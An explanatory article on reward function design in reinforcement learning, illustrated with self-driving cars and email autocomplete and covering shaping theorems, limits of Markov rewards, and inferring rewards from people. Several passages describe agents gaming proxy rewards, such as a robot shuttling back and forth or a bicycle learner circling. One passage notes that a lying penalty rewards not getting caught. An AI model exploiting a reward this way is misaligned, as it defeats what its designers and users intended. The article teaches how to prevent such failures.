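# Reward design in reinforcement learning, tested on self-driving cars and email completion

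## What a reward function is, and the two test cases

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. After the system acts, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number. Over many repetitions, the system shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The training procedure uses the reward function as given, so if its designer left something out or weighed it wrongly, the mistake affects the system's behaviour.

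A reward function is easy to write for a game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, received 0 at every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021, *Reward is enough*). Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that swapping the two signs would turn a superhuman Reversi player into one that is superhuman at losing. A game's rules supply its score, but most of the work people would like machines to do has no such score. Self-driving cars and email completion software, both already on the market, show the difficulty. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a drive or a suggestion good, but a reward function must still give each one a number.

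### Agent, policy and return

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues define the agent narrowly, so even its body, if it has one, belongs to the environment. The brakes of a self-driving car are therefore part of the environment, and the agent is the software that decides when to use them.

At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to that transition. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and it may give a fixed choice or a set of probabilities. A trajectory is one run of states and actions from start to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. For example, suppose a robot has to cross a grid of squares and gets a reward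 of −1 for every step. A route of seven steps has a return of −7 and a route of twelve has a return of −12, so even though nobody told the robot to look for the shortest route, training pushes it towards one.

Many designs also shrink rewards that arrive late. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step *t* by γ to the power *t*. With γ at 1 every reward counts in full, and with γ at 0 only the immediate one counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. If a car decides ten times a second, those 100 steps last ten seconds, and the reward for arriving after a ten-minute trip is practically zero. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, leave the discount out when they work out what a driving reward favours. They note that for tasks with a definite end, the undiscounted sum of rewards is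 generally considered the correct statement of the problem. Nearly all the driving papers they examined closely do discount, because it helps current algorithms to learn.

### Three levels at which to write a goal

A designer can state what is wanted for a policy, for a single trajectory or for a single step. Knox and colleagues write the three as *J*, *G* and *R*, and without discounting they fit together like this:

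$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,D}\,[\,G(\tau)\,],\qquad G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here π is a policy, τ is a trajectory it produces from a starting state drawn from a distribution *D*, and *s* and *a* are states and actions. A trajectory's score, *G*, is the sum of its step rewards, and a policy's score, *J*, is the expected score of its trajectories. We can't observe *J* directly, but we can estimate it by averaging *G* over many runs.

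Some invented figures show how the levels interact. Suppose a designer gives a car 100 points for arriving, −1 for each minute of travel and −5,000 for a collision. A fast policy needs 20 minutes, so an ordinary trip scores 80. One trip in a thousand ends in a collision halfway and scores −5,010. The policy's expected score is 0.999 × 80 − 0.001 × 5,010, or 74.91. A cautious policy that takes 25 minutes and never collides scores 75, which is slightly better. If the collision penalty were 4,000, the fast policy would score 75.91 and be the better one. By choosing the penalty, the designer has set how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision, perhaps without having thought about it in those terms.

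Each outcome that a reward counts, such as a collision or a minute of travel, is called an attribute. Learning algorithms work with *R*, but people find whole trips easier to judge than single steps, which is roughly why Knox and colleagues do most of their analysis on *G*. Regulators and companies tend to look at figures for a whole policy, such as miles per collision. Economists speak of utility rather than reward, and control engineers minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. An engineer who plans a car's path by minimising a cost, without any reinforcement learning, still has to decide what the cost includes.

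### What trains a policy and what judges it

The reward used in training can differ from the measure people use to judge the result. That measure is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that has not yet succeeded has received only zeros and has little to learn from. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts therefore often substitute a denser reward, which gives more frequent signals, and tune it by ad hoc trial and error until the results look good on the original measure. Adding reward only to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

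A true reward ranks behaviour as the people concerned would rank it on reflection. A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in that designers use because they do not know the true reward or cannot measure it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

Separating the training reward from the metric used to judge the result helps explain failures. If a trained car collides often, either the algorithm maximised its reward poorly, or it maximised it well and the reward tolerated collisions. Readers can't determine which from a collision count alone, but the return can help. Knox and colleagues found that most of the driving papers they examined closely for reward shaping reported other measures but not the return.

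Instead of writing a reward by hand, a designer can infer it from demonstrations of the task or from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is, and then used as the reward. Silver and colleagues see human feedback, from a thumbs-up to a survey, as a way to capture goals that people can recognise but cannot spell out. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they regard blind trust in a learned reward as unacceptable for driving. Learning the reward means the designer doesn't have to choose weights by hand, but somebody still has to decide whose judgements to collect and what to ask.

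### The car

For a self-driving car, the state includes the car's position and speed, the road, the signals and nearby road users. The action is a choice of steering and speed, repeated many times a second. A trajectory is one trip. The agent observes only part of the state because its sensors can't detect, for example, what the driver in the next lane intends to do.

Much of the value of a trip comes only at the end, when the passenger has or has not arrived. After a half-hour trip, the learner has to work out which of many thousands of small decisions deserve credit for the outcome. Knox and colleagues think this delay is part of why extra rewards along the way are appealing, such as rewards for keeping to the middle of the lane or leaving a wide gap. These rewards make learning easier, but they describe how somebody thinks a car should drive rather than what the trip is for.

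The environment also has to respond to the learner's actions. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless taxi company Waymo, compares using a simulator that replays recorded traffic to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but ignore the simulated car. A learner in such a replay would never find out that braking hard makes the driver behind brake too. Waymo says reinforcement learning needs simulation in which other traffic reacts.

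### The email

*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) treats text completion as a decision problem. A language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next words, generates *k* candidate completions. The state consists of every character typed so far in the sentence, plus the candidates and their probabilities. The agent can show one of the candidates in line with the text or wait, which gives it *k* + 1 actions. The user then presses a key, either to accept the suggestion or to type the next character. The language model generates new candidates, and the cycle repeats until the sentence is complete.

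If someone types "how a" and the agent suggests "how are you?", one keystroke can finish the sentence. If the person meant to ask how a colleague was getting on, reading the suggestion wastes a moment. Waiting for another letter has no immediate penalty and may improve the next guess, so the problem involves decisions over time. The agent cannot observe the intended sentence, so it has to treat the user's next key as partly random. Chitnis and colleagues made the reward proportional to the time a suggestion saves or loses. This is a defensible choice, but a designer could equally count accepted suggestions or ask users whether they were glad of the help.

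Designing a reward function is difficult for different reasons in the two cases. A self-driving car's trip runs for thousands of steps before its main outcome is known, though hardly anyone disputes that arriving unhurt is good. An email completion system gets feedback at the user's next keystroke, but that feedback only records whether the user accepted the suggestion or kept typing, not whether the email was better for them.

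### From imitation to reward

The developers of both products could put off deciding what a reward function should count, because they built the products largely by imitation. Waymo historically leaned heavily on data from human drivers to train and refine its driving, as it writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). But imitation was never its only method. Axios reports in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, at first relied on many specialised models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Google's Smart Compose also learned by imitation. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that learned from users' emails to predict what a person would type next, and that displayed its best guess only when its confidence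 passed a threshold.

Imitation has a built-in goal, which is to resemble the people in the data. That goal works well enough for much ordinary driving and email, but it doesn't specify which resemblances matter or give the system any reason to do better than the people it copies. In the Waymo talk *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents copying experts as a stage that needs correction afterwards, because the copied objective is incomplete or mis-specified.

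Waymo now trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. A second learned system, the Critic, looks for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo does not say in either post how it weighs these faults against one another.

Reinforcement learning is less established in email completion. Chitnis and colleagues say that it is not commonly applied to autocomplete, and their work is research, not a shipped product. In tests with simulated users who never mistyped and accepted every correct suggestion, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning improved typing speed over a fixed confidence threshold.

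### How mature is the subject?

In the standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, Knox and colleagues counted only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric is known in advance. Another textbook, *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has a short chapter, *Rewards* (O'Reilly), that calls reward design one of the field's fundamental problems. Abel and Herrmann (2025) devoted a lecture to reward in the Edinburgh course *Reinforcement Learning*. In a Harvard class, *Designing Reward Functions*, students design a ride-sharing service and are reminded that the reward was already given in their earlier work on decision problems.

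More seriously, Knox and colleagues could find no research on how to measure how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, and no written account of how practitioners check one. In their experience, designers train a policy, look at what it does and consider whether the reward might have caused any problems. The field therefore seems to lack a way to tell whether one reward is better than another, or by how much.

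Byrnes complains more broadly that textbooks spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it, and he calls for a field of reward function design. He worries about what reward would make a future agent with general, human-like ability care about people's welfare, but his example also applies to simpler systems. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it arrives only when somebody notices. A reply under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* includes existing work on reward shaping and on inferring rewards from behaviour in the proposed field.

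Silver and colleagues hypothesise that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They separate this from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that a reward can express any goal. They suggest that the particular reward may hardly matter. For example, an agent given +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to learn about tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied with *Scalar reward is not enough*, objecting to the use of a single number as the reward. If Silver and colleagues are right, the pebble collector would be very able, but all its abilities would serve the gathering of pebbles. The hypothesis therefore doesn't settle who writes the reward for a car or an email assistant, or what they should put in it.

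## What is proved about shaping rewards and about the limits of a single reward

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal seven squares away, and the designer gives it 10 points on arrival and nothing before. To speed up learning, the designer adds a point for every step that brings the robot closer. The direct route then scores 17. But if the robot takes two steps back and two forward on the way, it gains two points for the forward steps and loses nothing for the backward ones, so it scores 19. A second detour raises the total to 21. The highest-scoring policy is to shuttle back and forth and never arrive. Discounting at γ = 0.99 doesn't fix this, since the direct route is then worth about 16 points and endless shuttling close to 50.

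Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they tried to train a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In an early attempt, they rewarded the learner for heading towards the goal but did not penalize it for heading elsewhere, and it learned to ride in circles. The learning algorithm had worked properly, since circling was a good way to collect that reward.

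### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer first chooses a potential function, Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Roughly, the agent gains reward when it enters a more promising state and loses reward when it leaves one. Adding any shaping term of this kind does not change which policies are best, even if the designer is wrong about which states are promising.

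The proof takes one line. Discount the extra rewards along a trajectory and add them up:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, so only the terms from the start and end of the run remain. If the run is infinite, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term from the end goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, and the full ranking of policies is unchanged.

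Setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal fixes the shuttling robot. Without discounting, the robot now earns 1 for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away. A detour of two steps back and two forward adds up to zero, so the robot scores 17 with or without it.

With discounting, individual shaping rewards can seem to encourage idling. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still seven squares from the goal receives 0.99 × (−7) + 7, or 0.07, at every step. If it stands there forever, the discounted sum of those rewards is exactly 7, the same shaping reward that the direct route collects. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common misstatement by showing that steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

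*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other bonus of this type may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Even adding the same constant to the reward at every step can have this effect. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step, for example, gives the agent a point for every step it delays its arrival. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

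### Endings and first guesses

If a run ends at step *T*, the term γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) stays in the sum, and the agent's actions influence where the run ends. The usual fix, which Bahrpeyma credits to Grześ (2017), is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, including the bad ones.

Suppose the grid has a hole one square from the goal, and falling in ends the run. With no discounting, a robot that started seven squares from the goal and is now two squares away has collected 5 points of shaping. If Φ at the hole follows the distance rule and equals −1, the fall earns it 1 more, for a total of 6. A robot that reaches the goal collects 7, and one that falls into a hole near the start collects far less. The shaping therefore favors failing near the goal over failing near the start, a preference that the task never contained. If Φ is zero in the hole, the fall earns 2 and every ending totals 7. Those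 2 points only bring the robot up to the total that every run receives, so any penalty for falling belongs in the true reward.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), showed what this kind of shaping amounts to. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros in its table. Take another that receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) in every entry for state *s*. If the second table, *Q′*, equals *Q* + Φ, then its error is

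$$r+\gamma\max_b Q'(s',b)-Q'(s,a)=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the error of the shaped learner. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical corrections, and their tables always differ by Φ(*s*). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action makes the same choice with either table. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming this equivalence holds for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values.

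A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent gradually revises through experience. This fits Sutton and Barto's textbook advice, repeated by Knox and colleagues, that it is better to supply knowledge about good behaviour through the initial policy or initial values than through the reward. The reward should measure outcomes, and the agent should learn how to achieve them.

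The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful part of the environment. Even a sensible potential may help little. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit depends on the starting values and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to Φ can increase it. Because training budgets are finite, shaping with a poor Φ can still produce a worse policy than using no shaping.

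Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training, provided that each step uses the potential as it was when the agent left one state and as it was when the agent reached the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential during training. Extending the guarantee to arbitrary bonuses was harder. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential that also depends on the action, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) then showed that the conversion can change the best policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). Behboudian and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by fading the bonus out before training ends.

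### A hint that changes the task

An unsafe bonus can change the task without causing behaviour as obvious as circling. Knox starts from a grid where the aim is to reach the goal in the least average time, which a reward of −1 per step expresses exactly. If the designer instead gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step, training minimises the number of wrong steps rather than the average time to arrive.

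This second reward is the first with the naive bonus of +1 added. The robot no longer gains from shuttling, since it loses a point for each step back, and on an ordinary grid both rewards lead to a shortest route. They can lead to different routes when the designer's idea of "towards the goal" is a poor guide to time. Suppose three of the seven squares on the straight route are icy, and on each of them the robot slips and stays where it is four times out of five. The straight route then takes 19 steps on average, all of them aimed at the goal. A detour around the ice takes nine steps, one of which leads away from the goal.

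| Reward | Straight over the ice | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −19 | −9 |
| −1 per step, +1 for each step aimed at the goal | 0 | −1 |
| −1 per step, plus the change in Φ (minus distance, no discount) | −12 | −2 |

With the naive bonus, the robot learns to spend its time slipping on the ice. The potential adds 7 to both routes, so the detour keeps its ten-point lead. Knox raises the same worry, asking what happens if somebody moves the goal or if the designer was wrong about which actions lead to it. Published driving research includes rewards for keeping to the middle of the lane, which carry this risk whenever the car should be elsewhere.

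A bonus that the agent can collect only once, for reaching a milestone, avoids the shuttling problem, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which trajectories score highest. The paper also notes that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs. Language models write the paper's rewards, which need not take the potential form, so the paper claims no guarantee that they preserve the best policy.

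### Which tasks have a reward at all

So far the designer has had a true reward and wanted to add to it safely. But for some tasks, no true reward exists of the usual kind, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

If a task consists of following one fixed policy, designing the reward is trivial. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set this case aside because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

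*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks of each of three kinds cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. The three kinds are a set of acceptable policies, a partial order of policies from better to worse, and a partial order of trajectories of a fixed length. For example, a designer may want a robot on a grid to pick any one of four directions and stick to it. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward ranks those four policies above all others.

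A smaller case shows why. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, the reward must make the two actions equally good in each state. But then taking the same action in both states is optimal too. A Markov reward can't express this requirement because it applies to each choice separately, and the requirement is about the combination of choices.

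The designer can often fix this by adding information to the state. If the state records the robot's last direction, the reward can penalise turning. The email agent's state already includes the sentence so far, so its designer could penalise a suggestion that switches from British to American spelling mid-sentence.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it uses linear programming to look for a reward that scores the acceptable policies above those that differ from them by a single action. The researchers tested randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The procedure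 needs a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for a city street. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which may matter more for cars.

### What a goal must satisfy

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other end and asked which conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did. Four of their five conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

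- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity implies that if arriving is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than crashing, then there is some probability of a crash at which setting out is just as good as staying parked. Anyone who thinks that no amount of convenience justifies any risk of a crash rejects continuity, and so cannot express that view in a single reward.

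Together, the four conditions guarantee a utility for each whole history, and the change in utility at each step could serve as the agent's reward, but that reward might require a perfect memory. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes this requirement. Under this condition, adding the same first step before two futures may shrink the strength of preference between them by some factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, matches a set of preferences exactly when all five conditions hold. The two-state task fails the fifth condition because which action is better in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first.

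People often violate the first four conditions in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal and still pursue it inconsistently. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is little help to a designer who can observe only people's behaviour.

Skalse and Abate found that Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in each of three classes that people might well want. In the first class, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them. They proved that a single reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a rule that judges a policy by its worst score, or one that puts objectives in strict order of priority, as some engineers propose for driving.

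The second class involves aversion to risk. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would represent this preference by applying a curve to the return that makes each extra point count for less. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve across all conceivable trajectories. The proof includes trajectories that a particular environment may rule out, and there are exceptions when the designer knows the environment in detail.

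Tasks in the third class depend on what the agent could do, as well as what it does. The paper's example is "always be able to return to the start", and a driving version would be "always be able to stop before the car ahead". For any one known environment, a designer could work out which states meet the condition and write a suitable reward. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment.

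### As fast as possible, with a cap on crashes

Suppose a company wants its cars to arrive as fast as possible while crashing on no more than one trip in a thousand. The figures are invented, and the crash rates are far too high for a real car. A cautious policy takes 30 minutes and never crashes. A fast policy averages 20 minutes but crashes on two trips in a thousand, so it exceeds the limit and ranks below the cautious policy.

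If the car chooses at random before each trip, driving fast on 40 per cent of trips and cautiously on the rest, its average time is 26 minutes and its crash probability is 0.8 in a thousand. This mixed policy is within the cap and averages four minutes less than the cautious one, so it ranks higher.

No reward can produce both rankings. Under any reward at all, the expected score of the mixed policy is

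$$J(\text{mixed})=0.4\,J(\text{fast})+0.6\,J(\text{cautious})$$

If the cautious policy scores higher than the fast one, this average must be lower than the cautious policy's score. With a reward of −1 per minute and a penalty for each crash, the first ranking requires a penalty above 5,000 and the second requires one below 5,000. At exactly 5,000, all three policies score −30, so the reward doesn't favor staying under the cap.

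Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constrained problems can violate independence. The example also breaks continuity. Driving fast on half its trips gives the car an average of 25 minutes and puts it exactly at the cap, but with any larger share its policy ranks below the cautious one. Skalse and Abate count capped problems among those that no single reward can express, unless the cap makes no difference or the two objectives already agree.

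A designer could still set a high penalty, but whether it keeps the car under the cap depends on the roads. A penalty of 6,000 works here, since the fast policy scores −32 and the cautious one −30. But in a quieter town the fast policy might crash on only 1.5 trips in a thousand. It would then score −29 and beat the cautious policy, while still breaking the cap.

The alternative is to keep the two totals separate and minimise travel time subject to a cap on the crash rate. Training can do this by raising the crash penalty while the measured rate is above the cap and lowering it while the rate is below. Skalse and Abate point out that algorithms for constrained problems already exist. Measuring the crash rate is still hard, because estimating a very low rate takes an enormous number of trips.

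A regulator can check a crash rate against a cap without first deciding how many minutes of travel a crash is worth. For a car on public roads, that seems a good enough reason to use a cap, even though it is a crude account of what a crash is worth. A cap ranks a policy just under the limit far above one just over it, although the two hardly differ. Bowling and colleagues' axioms exclude preferences of this kind, so one could object that caps are irrational.

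Designers can also replace the single Markov reward with a reward that has several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward picks out that set. Another option is to use temporal logic to specify what must happen over the course of a run. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one ordering of policies that linear temporal logic can express and Markov rewards cannot, and another where the reverse holds.

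### The task has to come first

All of these theorems assume that somebody has already settled the task. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which behaviour she wants and only has to convey it to an agent, Bob. Bowling and colleagues assume a preference between every pair of gambles. The capped example takes the limit of one crash in a thousand trips as given.

Neither driving nor email completion comes with a stated true reward. Knox and colleagues note that without one, as in driving, even the distinction between true reward and shaping becomes unclear. A reward for keeping a wide gap to the car in front belongs in a potential if it is a hint about avoiding collisions, but in the true reward if passengers value the gap for itself. The mathematics doesn't determine which case applies. In email completion, potential-based shaping would preserve the best policy whether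 the objective was to get suggestions accepted or to save the writer time, so it doesn't determine which objective is right either.

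## Rewards inferred from people or found by search

The theorems on shaping assume that the designer already has the true reward. A designer who doesn't can try to infer it from people's behaviour, their choices between two options, or a reward they have written down. The designer can also have a computer try many rewards and keep the one that trains the best agent.

### Working back from behaviour

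Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, usually demonstrations by somebody competent. The designer typically lists some features of a trajectory, such as its length in minutes, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then searches for the weights.

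Suppose a driver can get to work in 20 minutes by a route with a difficult turn across oncoming traffic, or in 25 minutes by a route without it, and she always takes the longer one. If she loses 1 point per minute and always picks the best route, the penalty for the turn must be at least 5 points. Her choices fit a penalty of 6 points and a penalty of 6,000 equally well. They even fit a reward of zero for everything, since both routes are then equally good.

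We can narrow this down by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. In a common version, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its return. If the driver takes the longer route on nine days out of ten, its return must be higher than the shorter route's by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, so the turn lowers her return by about 7.2 points.

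That figure depends on how consistent we assume she is. If she is half as sensitive to differences in return, the same nine days out of ten imply a gap of 4.4 and a penalty of 9.4 for the turn. If she has never heard of the shorter route and takes the longer one by habit, the algorithm will still infer a penalty for the turn, even though her choices give no evidence about it.

Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. Other researchers have tried to improve the models by adding detail by hand or by learning them from data. Skalse and Abate instead ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, and they seek exact conditions for each standard model. This matters because no one will have a perfect model of how people make decisions.

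### Fitting a reward to choices

Few people can demonstrate a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks better. Preference learning relies on judgements of this kind. People watch pairs of short clips and say which they prefer, and the algorithm usually assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the two returns:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)}+e^{G(B)}}$$

If A has a return of 2 and B a return of 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. With equal returns it is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 3 the probability of choosing the better clip is about 95 per cent. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers use the same formula to train reward models for text.

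*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls this the dominant model of preference but gives a reason to doubt it. If a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, a two-step clip of it walking towards the goal and a two-step clip of it walking away both have a return of −2. The model therefore predicts that people will be evenly split between the clips, although nearly everybody would prefer the first.

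An alternative is to use regret, which is the return lost by making the choices in a clip instead of the best ones available. Walking towards the goal has no regret, while walking away for two steps has a regret of 4, because the robot has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it was. If we replace the return in the formula with minus the regret, the chance of preferring the first clip rises to 98 per cent.

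In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) found that regret described people's choices better than return did, and that the choice of model affected how well the learned rewards performed. They left tests with deep learning for future work. They also suggested nudging people to answer more in line with the regret model, which may be reasonable for paid annotators but seems a poor way to find out what passengers want.

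Using the wrong model can also produce a reward that works until something changes. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes return, it will learn to give the robot 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. This equals the original −1 per step plus the potential-based bonus for getting closer, so the best policy stays the same. But if the goal then moves, the learned reward still leads the robot to the old place, whereas the original reward would have led it to the new one.

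### What more data cannot settle

More data would reduce the effect of chance in all of these examples, but some uncertainty would remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards can't be told apart even with unlimited data of several kinds, including expert demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data can't distinguish it from some others.

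Preference learning can fail to distinguish rewards that lead to different behavior. Suppose people compare only ten-step clips from the middle of a run. A penalty of 1 point per step takes 10 off every clip, and a bonus of 1 point per step adds 10. The formula uses only the difference between two returns, so both rewards predict the same choices. But replacing the penalty with the bonus adds 2 points per step, which is enough to make an agent delay its arrival. To tell the two rewards apart, the designer would need clips of different lengths or clips that show the end of a run.

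Skalse and colleagues also study when such ambiguity matters, which depends on how the designer plans to use the reward. A car that only makes the commute in the earlier example will drive the same way whether the penalty for the turn is 6 or 6,000. If roadworks stretch the 25-minute route to an hour, the car should take the turn under the lower penalty and avoid it under the higher one. We can't tell from her old commute which she would want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines these results with the work on wrong models of behaviour and on measuring how far apart two rewards are.

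### A written reward as evidence

If many rewards fit the evidence, an agent could consider all of them instead of picking one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that people write by hand. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them, so the paper uses those situations to interpret the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted.

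The method again assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features. Call the written weights *w̃*, the training environment *M̃*, and some candidate for the intended weights *w*. The probability that *w* is what the designer had in mind is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that an agent collects in the training environment when it follows the written reward. The product *w*ᵀφ̃ is the score this behaviour would get if *w* were the true reward. A candidate becomes more probable if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores highly under that candidate. β is how good we assume the designer is at writing rewards, and *P*(*w*) is how likely *w* seemed beforehand. *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't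 become more probable just because every behaviour scores highly under it.

In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, and she wants it to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Because it crossed no lava in training, the formula multiplies the weight on lava by zero. Whatever reward Alice wrote, the robot is as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. In the abstract for the conference talk, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who thinks of clean roads and a car that then goes too fast on snow.

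The robot still has to plan a path while uncertain about the reward. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. If it plans by the average, which is 0, it walks straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the path that does best under the worst reward it considers plausible, so it treats lava as −10 and goes around.

They tested this on simulated maps in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. The robot avoided the lava far more reliably with this method than when it followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical readings for each square. All the approaches did worse when the written reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

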